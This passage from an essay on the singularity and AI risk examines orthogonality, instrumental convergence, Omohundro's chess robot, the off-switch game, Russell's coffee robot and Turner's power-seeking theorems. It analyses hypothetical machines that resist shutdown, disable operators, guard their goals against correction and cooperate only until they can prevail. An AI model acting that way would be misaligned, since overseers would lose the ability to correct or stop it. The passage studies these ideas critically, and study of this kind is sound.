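The most popular hopeful answer is that people will become the superhumans, so no separate species of machine will arise. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds this view and describes the singularity as a merger of human biology with technology. Eden found that much of the confusion in the debate comes from using "singularity" both for this merger, in which our descendants overcome disease, ageing and hunger, and for the arrival of superintelligent machines, which may be among the greatest threats to human existence.

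Chalmers reaches a similar preference by elimination. In a world with machines far beyond human intelligence, people could be extinct, isolated from the machines, inferior to them, or integrated with them, and he finds only integration attractive. One way to integrate is to copy a human brain into a computer and then improve the copy. The copy would probably keep human values, including the bad ones, but people would at least understand those faults. He expects that, in the long run, anyone who wanted to keep up with the machines would have to give up the biological brain entirely.

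Minds formed by merging people with machines would be more familiar, but they could still be dangerous. An enhanced person would keep the ambition and fear that, according to the no-motive argument, machines lack. Vinge also asked what fellow feeling a mind that kept growing without limit could have for the person it once was.

The order of events also matters. Chalmers thought it quite possible that researchers would build superhuman machines before they could copy or enhance a brain, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are trained models, not copies of brains. If superhuman machines arrive first, people could still merge with them later, perhaps because the machines are designed to value human enhancement. But Kurzweil's happy ending would then depend on the machines already being friendly, which is what it was supposed to explain.

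A second hope is that greater intelligence brings better morals. Yudkowsky recalled in *The Singularitarian Principles* that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and had expected super-ethical behavior to look like kindness and love. By 2001 he still thought a superintelligence would probably be super-ethical, but considered it unknown whether that would look like kindness and love. If superintelligences had no particular reason to be fond of people, they might break us up into spare atoms, and he conceded that they might be right to do so.

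The philosophical version goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers points out that if Kant was right and intelligence goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign. People would also find it harder to fix the machines' values in advance, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would reject any values it found irrational.

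Chalmers himself leans towards David Hume's view that reason alone sets no goals, though he is not certain. Each step in the Kantian argument could fail. Intelligence may not come with rationality in Kant's rich sense, and values might depend on intelligence without improving as it grows. Even if every step is right, a perfectly moral machine need not be good for us. Chalmers mentions that replacing people with more intelligent and complex beings would be bad from a human standpoint but an improvement according to some moral theories. Anyone who relies on moral progress to keep humanity safe must therefore also assume that the correct morality favours humanity's survival.

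### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Under his orthogonality thesis, an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible.

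Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. By that definition the thesis is close to obvious, because a method that finds the best route to one destination will usually find the best route to another. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

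Hume's view would support the thesis directly. If beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, a machine could know every moral truth and not be moved to act on any of them. But Bostrom does not want to rely on Hume alone. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that it had nothing we would recognize as a belief or a desire.

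He illustrates the difference between being intelligent and being reasonable with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except for any that will happen on a Tuesday. He will choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be highly intelligent in how he plans around it.

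Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely they are. Some writers have tried to show that hostile minds are likely by arguing that the space of possible minds is vast and that most of them would be bad for us. Danaher (2012), in *The Singularity: Overview and Framework*, answers that this would follow only if every possible mind were equally probable, and engineers do not choose at random. They try to build machines that people want to use. Bostrom's thesis means that safety is not guaranteed, but anyone who wants to show that hostility is probable has to consider how people actually build these machines.

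A machine without a wicked goal could still cause trouble. Chalmers imagines a powerful machine that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and concludes that people could not expect to survive in the long run. Hanson had replied to such worries that it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers doubts that a much more powerful machine would have any reason to keep obeying our laws, and suspects that its own laws would protect us about as well as ours protect ants.

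### Müller and Cannon on two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the orthogonality thesis is true in Bostrom's sense. Their complaint is that it does not fit the argument in which people use it. They set out that argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
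3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They say the first premise is plausible if "intelligence" means the general kind that people have, only more of it, and the second is plausible if it means skill in reaching a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of its main term is invalid, even if each premise is true by itself.

If both premises refer to general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could realize that this was a strange way to live, and a mind greater than ours in every respect should be able to do the same. The first premise becomes doubtful if both refer instead to skill at reaching goals. Programs already play Go better than any person without threatening anyone, because they process nothing outside the game.

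Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine would become dangerous only if it had the general's ability. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories about risk, it can work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But it can never work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

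They consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to hold that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to find out by reflecting. They object that people who warn about AI rarely state or defend this assumption, and that it would make it hard to say why human extinction is bad. The second is to hold that the machine might see what is right and still not be moved to do it. They concede that this is possible, but say that it needs its own argument and that anyone who accepts it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

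This second repair is better than they allow, because if the risk argument can do without the orthogonality thesis, it reaches the same conclusion with one premise fewer. A defender can also grant that AlphaGo+++ may be able to consider whether Go is important. When people question a goal, they usually weigh it against other things they care about, such as their health or their children. A machine that cared only about winning at Go would have nothing else to weigh it against, and Bostrom gives a reason why it would keep the goal, which is that it is more likely to win in the future if it still wants to. The person brought up on paperclips would still have other human concerns to weigh against them.

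Human examples also prove less than Müller and Cannon need. They show that some intelligent beings revise their goals, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that some others would not. Very intelligent people still want very different things after a lifetime of reflection.

Müller and Cannon do establish that nobody can settle the matter by definition. A machine general enough to escape human control might turn out to reflect on its goals in ways its makers did not intend, and whether it would then become kinder is an open question. This does little to help the no-motive argument, because step 2 fails for a machine that can revise its goals, as in Wilks's case. Even if machines never acquire that ability, Müller and Cannon expect that AI highly capable of reaching its goals could do very significant damage, perhaps catastrophic, through bad design or bad use.

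### Anissimov, Munkittrick and the machine without hands

Anissimov, who wrote the futurist blog Accelerating Future, called the singularity the biggest single threat to humanity. Munkittrick (2011) quoted him at length in *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity* and disagreed.

Anissimov argued that a machine could end human life without hating anyone. People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, and a change of a few dozen degrees in surface temperature, or a different atmosphere, would kill them. A machine powerful enough to cause such a change might do so while pursuing something else, "simply by not taking our preferences into account". People respect one another's preferences because of evolution and upbringing. Another kind of mind would do so only if someone had done the hard work of building that respect into it.

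Munkittrick noticed that his disbelief grew whenever he read about a machine taking physical action. He asked how a computer would remove the atmosphere, since software has no hands. Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, can attack people only because its makers connect it to both the nuclear missiles and an army of robots. On a closed network it would have been trapped, and if it did launch the missiles, it would destroy its own power supply. Munkittrick thought it preposterous that very smart scientists would let a machine persuade them to release it. He also asked what it could do once released, since nobody can build an economy without human workers overnight. He advised people not to worry until robots did all the work.

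The same dispute had come up at the 1998 symposium, where the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that superhuman beings would still depend on everyone else for physical power, and Vinge replied that they would soon have their own infrastructure. Chalmers had also addressed the closed network a few months before Munkittrick wrote. He argued that people would not need to be fools to give a machine access to the internet and to physical equipment, because many of the machine's benefits depend on that access.

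Chalmers was right about this. Companies now sell AI agents that browse the web, run programs and send messages, and customers connect them to their accounts without being tricked into it, because an agent without access is of little use. AI systems also operate laboratory equipment remotely, as Clark mentioned in Bangkok, which brings software even closer to handling physical objects. An agent with access to money could also pay people to do physical work, and they might never learn who had hired them. Munkittrick treated a closed network as the ordinary case, but it is now a precaution that somebody has to insist on.

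His point about the economy has held up better. Power stations, mines and chip plants still need many people, and these are the same slow industries that Thorstad counts as bottlenecks to growth. A machine that killed everyone today would run out of electricity before long, so the sudden catastrophe that Munkittrick mocked remains hard to believe.

But the limit protects people only from a machine that plans ahead and needs to keep running. Munkittrick assumes such a machine when he says that self-preservation should be a basic feature of any real artificial general intelligence. That assumption gives the machine a goal of its own, which undercuts any argument that machines are harmless because they have no goals. It also gives the machine a reason to wait until robots can do the work. A machine with no drive to survive would not be deterred at all. The limit also does not rule out harm short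 of extinction. Munkittrick grants in passing that a rogue machine might wreck our communications networks, but much else depends on those networks.

### What a hostile outcome requires

Danaher divides the case for a hostile singularity into three theses, which makes it easier to see who disagrees with whom. The explosion thesis is that Good's intelligence explosion will happen, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. The unfriendliness thesis is that any AI above the human level is highly likely to have goals opposed to ours or to act against our goals. The inevitability thesis is that people cannot avoid creating such an AI. Its strong form adds that the AI will have the power to get what it wants, while the weaker form leaves open that people could contain it.

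The strong forms of the three theses together imply disaster, but rejecting one of them can completely change that conclusion. Someone who thinks machines will probably be unfriendly by default, but that people can steer research towards friendly ones, has reason for what Danaher calls cautious optimism. Muehlhauser (2012) held roughly this position, arguing that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Someone who thinks intelligence brings good morals should want as much intelligence as possible, as soon as possible.

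Danaher's theses are stronger than a hostile outcome needs, however. They are what someone must believe in order to *expect* disaster. For a disaster to happen, weaker claims are enough:

| Thesis | Weaker claim that would be enough | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Machines surpass human intelligence, by whatever route | Thorstad and Hanson doubt runaway growth, which leaves the weaker claim standing |
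| Unfriendliness | One sufficiently powerful machine has goals that conflict with human interests | Kant's followers expect reason to correct bad goals, and Müller and Cannon ask why it would not |
| Inevitability | People could prevent it but fail to, and the machine is able to act | Munkittrick doubts that software can act without human help |

Danaher accepted the weaker claim about intelligence and noted that many of the consequences of an explosion would also follow from machines that were merely more intelligent than people. He put the probability of such machines at about 0.75. He thought a highly competent one would more likely than not have goals opposed to ours. He believed that benevolence should increase with intelligence, but was not confident enough in that belief to rely on it. He was most pessimistic about avoiding the outcome, for much the same reasons as Vinge, but gave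 no figure.

With his numbers, the risk depends heavily on that last step. If the second probability is at least 0.5, the chance of a superhuman machine with hostile goals is at least 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The chance of disaster is this figure multiplied by the chance that such a machine can act on its goals and that nobody stops it. If that chance is one in ten, the result is nearly 4 percent, and if it is one in two, almost 19 percent. The inputs are his guesses from 2012, but the same calculation works with anyone's. A person can think a hostile machine quite likely and still think disaster unlikely if the safeguards are good.

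The word "hostile" rarely means ill will in this dispute. Eden concluded this after years of organizing conference sessions on the singularity and co-editing a volume in which critics answered each essay. Nearly all the careful writers reject the robot uprising of the films as a fantasy that gives machines human emotions for no reason. The danger they describe is indifference. A superintelligence might destroy a city with as little thought as a road builder gives an anthill. People harm animals in a similar way. They keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and they hunted the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it.

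This finding concerns what informed people claim and does not prove that machines will be indifferent. It does show that the no-motive argument misses their claim. Pointing out that a computer has no hatred or ambition answers the portrayal of machines in films, but Anissimov and Bostrom already agree that a machine need have neither. Indifference alone is harmless, and an indifferent machine becomes dangerous only when it has a goal whose pursuit interferes with us. In the same way, an anthill is safe until somebody wants to build a road there, and the sea mink was safe until somebody wanted its fur. How many goals would put a machine in conflict with us is a separate question.

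## Omohundro's chess robot: does any goal lead a machine to seek power?

In "The Basic AI Drives", the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot whose only goal is to win at chess will be dangerous unless its makers design it very carefully. He chose chess because winning at it looks like a goal that could never bring a machine into conflict with anyone. He argued that the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, try to copy itself onto other people's machines, and gather resources whatever the risk to others. He also presented the argument in a talk, after Ron Arkin had spoken about the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro told them that "even chess robots have the potential to be harmful" (*AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009).

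A chess robot that is switched off can't win games. If the robot can foresee that someone may turn it off, and can act to prevent this, then plans in which it stays on will usually score higher than plans in which it doesn't. Nobody has to program a survival instinct, because the robot comes to prefer staying on through its ordinary search for good plans. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this and explained it to friends, while adults at some of his lectures stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

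The other behaviours follow in the same way. More computing power lets the robot look further ahead, and money buys computing power. A copy on somebody else's server can go on playing if the original breaks. The robot also has reason to protect its goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, gives the example of someone trying to change the robot's goal so that it plays checkers too. The robot resists because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions. A very poor system might let a marketer pay it to adopt the goal of promoting his products if it would otherwise probably be shut down.

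Ordinary chess programs do none of this, because they process nothing outside the game. Omohundro's argument applies to a machine that plans in the wider world, takes into account that people can turn it off, and has some way of stopping them. Samuel's checkers program met none of these conditions, but an AI agent with access to a company's servers and email could meet all of them.

### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

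Four years later Bostrom generalized the argument from chess to almost any goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with its final goals. Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* gives the example of a runner who buys new shoes to help complete a marathon. Few final goals call for running shoes, but Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would make a wide range of final goals more likely to be achieved in a wide range of situations. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources.

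None of this requires the machine to feel anything. In the terms used here, the chess robot needs a goal in the functional sense but no motive. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which Bostrom thinks is misleading because the word suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. People file their tax returns because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want to do, but nobody would say they have a drive to file.

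Modest goals do not obviously avoid the problem. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Bostrom describes a machine that has to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be perfectly certain that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps testing. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine gives up nothing it values by running more tests, it will go on acquiring resources to run them.

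Bostrom attaches conditions to the thesis that people usually leave out. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The need for intelligence can also fall, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Software that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal survives. An agent may deliberately change its own goals, for instance to convince possible partners that it will keep its promises. It may also gain nothing by pursuing resources that equally powerful rivals have already taken. The thesis applies most strongly to a single superintelligence without serious competition, which is one form that a strong singularity could take.

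### What it costs to leave the switch alone

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to a machine, leaving it unfinished is worth 0, and there is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch the machine off before it finishes. The machine can prevent this, perhaps by locking a door, but doing so subtracts 0.02 from the value. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it locks the door, it is certain to finish, and the value is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A machine that simply maximizes expected value will therefore lock the door.

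The robot would do so whenever the chance of shutdown is above 0.02, and the same calculation applies if its goal is to fetch coffee or cure a disease. But the example treats the shutdown as an accident, like a power cut, whereas people usually switch a machine off for a reason.

Now suppose the operator intervenes exactly when the finished task would turn out badly, with a value of −5. If the machine leaves the switch alone, it still gets 0.90, because the bad cases end in shutdown and count as 0. If it locks the door, it gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) − 0.02 = 0.38.

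| | Value when the operator would not intervene (0.9) | Value when the operator would intervene (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is an accident; machine allows it | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Shutdown is an accident; machine prevents it | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Operator stops only bad outcomes; machine allows it | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Operator stops only bad outcomes; machine prevents it | 0.98 | −5.02 | 0.38 |

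In the second situation, the switch is valuable to the machine because the operator's decision prevents a mistake the machine could not have recognized by itself.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a general result. Turing had suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and the paper examines when a machine would let them. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action but does not know exactly the action's value to a human, U. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

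A rational human lets the robot proceed when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0:

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

Without the human, the robot can expect at most the larger of E[U] and 0. Waiting is never worse than that, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the example, U is 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, even if bypassing the human carries no penalty, while waiting is worth 0.9.

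The result no longer holds if the human's choice is unrelated to U. Waiting is then worth pU, where p is the chance that the human lets the robot proceed, which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or stopping. The human is only a source of random shutdowns, as in the first half of the table.

So the game shows how to build a machine that leaves its switch alone, but the conditions are demanding. The robot's goal has to be the human's benefit, and the robot has to be unsure what that is. A machine that values only the finished task would still assign a value of 1 to the cases that the operator values at −5. It would lock the door even if it understood perfectly well why the operator was coming to switch it off.

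The human also has to be reasonably competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch. In the same numerical example as before, suppose the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.9 − 1.4e, which is more than 0.38 as long as e is below about 37 percent, so the machine should defer even to quite a poor judge. But if the machine is more confident and puts the chance of a bad outcome at 1 percent instead of 10, it should defer only to an operator who errs less than about 7 percent of the time.

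A completely confident robot should defer only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this too, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms it for a version in which the robot has to estimate the human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is less than fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain. After a strong singularity, a machine far more intelligent than humans might see its operators much as the car sees the toddler, and it could stop deferring to them even if it was wrong about them.

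### LeCun and Zador against Russell

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Humans have both because evolution gave our ancestors a survival instinct and a taste for status, but a machine without that history would have no reason to want to take over. They thought weapons and lost jobs were more realistic worries. Their argument is step 1 of the no-motive argument with a biological explanation added.

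Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, answered in a public Facebook discussion with the example of a robot that is rewarded only for delivering coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button because, as Russell had put it elsewhere, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot has no hatred and no survival instinct, and Russell regarded the conclusion as a simple mathematical observation.

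This argument is mathematically correct, provided that the robot loses less by pressing the button than it gains by removing the risk. LeCun's replies were mostly about whether anybody would build such a robot. He pointed out that it has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also argued that engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could add terms to the objective whenever they noticed bad behaviour, much as societies pass laws. If everything else failed, he said, a second machine designed only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

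The point about finished tasks is a good reason to give machines tasks that end, but many of the tasks people want to delegate, such as running a warehouse or defending a network, do not. Safeguards also help. In the locked-door example, a penalty of just over 0.08 for interfering with the switch is enough to make the machine leave it alone. But the penalty covers only what its author thought of as interference. If the machine can keep the operator busy elsewhere by giving up the same 0.02, and nobody has listed that as interference, it is back at 0.98. Samuel could close such gaps one at a time because his program had no reason to keep them open. A machine that plans around its objective does have a reason, just as the chess robot has a reason to resist being switched to checkers, because it would achieve less of its old objective under the new one. LeCun's mechanism for adding terms works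 if people install it before the machine can obstruct it. His guard machine has to notice the problem in time, and somebody has to get its objective right too.

People still raise the biological objection. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* criticizes the instrumental convergence thesis for treating AI too much like an evolved organism, and argues that properly designed systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control. But evolution plays no part in Russell's example, so the comparison with organisms doesn't apply to it. The "properly designed" condition matters more, and Omohundro set a similar one when he wrote that the robot would misbehave only without special precautions. The two sides disagree more about how hard it is to design a machine properly than about what a badly designed one would do.

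### Turner's theorem

Russell's robot has one particular goal, but the instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, set out to prove a result about most of them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites LeCun and Zador's essay among the works that attribute fears of power-seeking machines to treating machines like people. Turner and his colleagues aimed to show that the tendency to seek power comes instead from the structure of the environment. The paper appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2021.

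In a toy version of the argument, a machine must choose between two paths. The first leads to a single end state, in which the machine is off. The second lets it choose among three other end states. Nobody knows the machine's goal, so each of the four end states gets a value drawn independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each is equally likely to have the highest value, so the second path is better 3 times in 4. If that path led to 999 end states, it would be better 999 times in 1,000.

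The proof works by swapping the values of end states. Suppose that being off is worth 10 and the other end states are worth 5, 3 and 0, so the machine prefers to be off. Swapping the 10 with the 5 gives a machine that prefers to stay on, as does swapping it with the 3 or the 0. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has three reshuffled versions that favour staying on. Of the 24 ways to arrange these four numbers, 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour staying on.

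Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind for a large class of models called Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They also gave a definition of power. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward it gets for being there, and the average E runs over possible reward functions. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to future rewards, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the state of being off has a power of 1/2, because there is only one reward to collect there. A state from which the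 agent can move to any of three lasting end states has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three such rewards.

Optimal agents don't necessarily seek power in this sense. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is best for two thirds of goals, because the extra options are a detour for most agents. The theorem about shutdown concerns agents that maximize their average reward over the very long run. In many environments the off state is a dead end, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids it. An agent that cares only about its next step, with γ at 0, has no reason to choose a path for what comes later.

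The original theorems guaranteed only that at least half of the reshuffled goals favour the path with more options. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised that minimum to three quarters for a case like the toy example. They also mention that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

### The assumptions, and Turner's later reservations

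The theorems assume that the agent behaves optimally, knows what state it is in, and lives in a finite world with suitable symmetries. They also assume a spread of possible goals in which every reshuffling of rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are only partly observable, trained systems are rarely optimal, and designers usually try to specify a good reward instead of picking one blindly. They say their results do not prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power, and they only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

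Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. A procedure that always presses the same button is not retargetable. Their main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that is notoriously hard for learning programs. An early deep-learning system explored so badly that it never left the first room, so no reward for treasure elsewhere could have made it leave. Most such rewards would make a system that explores well leave, since far more final scenes exist outside the room than in it. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and therefore more subject to the statistics of the toy case. On this account, learning agents were harmless in 2022 because they could not yet carry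 out long plans.

But a footnote in the same paper undermines much of the practical conclusion by citing an essay Turner wrote that year, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward changes a neural network during training so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before the reward. That does not ensure that the finished network tries to obtain reward, just as a dog trained with biscuits need not organize its whole life around them. If he is right, counting reward functions doesn't count the goals of trained machines. Somebody would still have to show which goals training produces, which the theorem does not do.

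### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent may not seek power even if power would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The claim that most agents would pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would help them, and the claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently is much stronger still. Arguments about catastrophe depend on the strongest claim, but Thorstad finds that the usual defences support only the weaker ones.

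He objects to the counting of states by imagining that the single off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can never leave and in which it only counts sheep in various ways. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most goals favour going there. On this reasoning, engineers could apparently solve the shutdown problem by telling their machines about Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible machine would treat the sheep-counting states as equivalent, but that concedes that the number of states does not determine what a machine will do.

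The reply is still correct, but it weakens the defender's case less than Thorstad suggests. Dismissing Dreamland requires assuming that the machine's goal concerns something outside it, such as coffee or chess games. That assumption is substantive but mild, since people build agents to affect things outside the machine. However, the defender can no longer draw a conclusion about nearly all goals without making any assumptions.

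Thorstad also objects that reshuffled goals are often not realistic possibilities. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can imagine a version of him with the opposite preference, but that does not mean he is lucky to have turned out as he did. A machine that learned from a vast amount of human writing may likewise be very unlikely to end up with a random set of values. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours for research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is a fair reply to the idea that machines must take every order literally. It is weak evidence of how a model would act, because GPT-4o was only answering a question and did not have to sacrifice a task to give the decent answer. Experiments that put models in such situations are a better test.

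The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), had already asked what instrumental rationality alone would make an agent do if its desires were random. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, or leave it more choices later. He did not find biases towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the result gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might not keep a machine's options open, because it would leave the machine with fewer agents to interact with. This is true for some goals, such as those that require trading partners, but a machine with a reason to keep people around would not necessarily have a reason to leave them in charge.

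Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend the part of the thesis that is right. An agent has more power, in his main sense, when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. Survival is usually such a position, because a machine that stays on can nearly always get the result of being off by doing nothing, and it can get other results too.

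Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then the ranking no longer works. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose, even with only three outcomes. In position A, a machine can rule out one outcome, making the other two equally likely. In position B, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. A goal that is easy to satisfy, with two outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gives an expected value of 1 in A and 0.8 in B. A goal that is hard to satisfy, with one outcome worth 1 and two worth 0, gives 0.5 in A and 0.6 in B. Neither position is simply more powerful, so nobody can say which a machine will choose without knowing what kind of goals it is likely to have.

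These results, except Turner and Tadepalli's, also assume that the machine consistently maximizes something. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, questioned this in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). She argued that behaviour can be more or less goal-directed, and imagined a scale that starts with an ordinary thermostat. A thermostat that also opens and closes the windows is further along. The scale ends with a system that pays for research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. Companies have good reasons to want machines some way along the scale, because such machines get work done. It is not clear that they have any reason to want one that builds a mining empire, or that the kind of goal-directedness that sells would lead a machine to try to seize power.

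This may be the most practical objection, since it gives engineers something to aim for. It is less reassuring about where development leads, because customers pay for agents that finish longer tasks with less supervision and work around obstacles, which can include an operator's interruption. Grace also concedes that people, who are far from perfect maximizers, are close enough to cause alarm.

### Step 2 and a hostile strong singularity

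The machine has no motives, and nobody asked it to lock the door. It does so because people gave it a task and a planning method that together make this the better plan. Preventing people from switching it off is what Samuel called a "subsidiary intention", so even someone who accepts everything Samuel believed about machines has to reject step 2.

In the off-switch game, a machine that aims at people's benefit, is unsure what that is, and trusts their judgment has good reason to stay within their control. Grace's half-hearted agents might never consider locking the door. A defender of step 2 can therefore still say that some machines without motives do only what people ask. But this does not follow from their lack of motives, because the robot that waits and the robot that locks the door both lack them.

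The doubts about prediction matter less for a strong singularity. Tarsney's ranking fails when each option has advantages the other lacks, but no position is better for any goal than absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The thesis may predict little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful have strong rivals and a bid for control is risky, but a machine far beyond human intelligence might face no such rivals. Tarsney adds that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

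Self-improvement also makes protecting goals more important. A machine that designs its successor has an instrumental reason to give it the same final goal, because a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. This helps people if the goal is good, because it counters the gradual drift that Clark calculated. But a machine whose goal is slightly wrong has a reason to pass on the error and to resist anyone who tries to correct it.

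Whether a superintelligent machine would turn hostile, in the sense of indifference, depends on which goals its training gives it and how single-mindedly it pursues them. The theorems assume both, so they are still not a forecast. Thorstad may be right that machines which learn from human writing will also pick up human scruples, but past good behaviour would not show that they had. Bostrom points out that a machine with an alien goal may cooperate with people as long as cooperation serves that goal, and stop as soon as it expects to do better without them. A weak singularity could last for years under machines of this kind without open conflict, because cooperating is the better plan for them while people are strong enough to stop them.

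## Searle's 2014 review: can a machine without a mind be a threat?

The robot that locks the door to protect its task has a goal but no wants. The American philosopher John Searle thought that describing machines this way misleads people about what to fear. In "What Your Computer Can't Know", published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, he reviewed *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warns that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Searle concluded that superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger, because they have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Unlike Samuel, who simply asserted that machines have no will, Searle had a theory of why they can't have one.

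### Calculators, money and the Chinese Room

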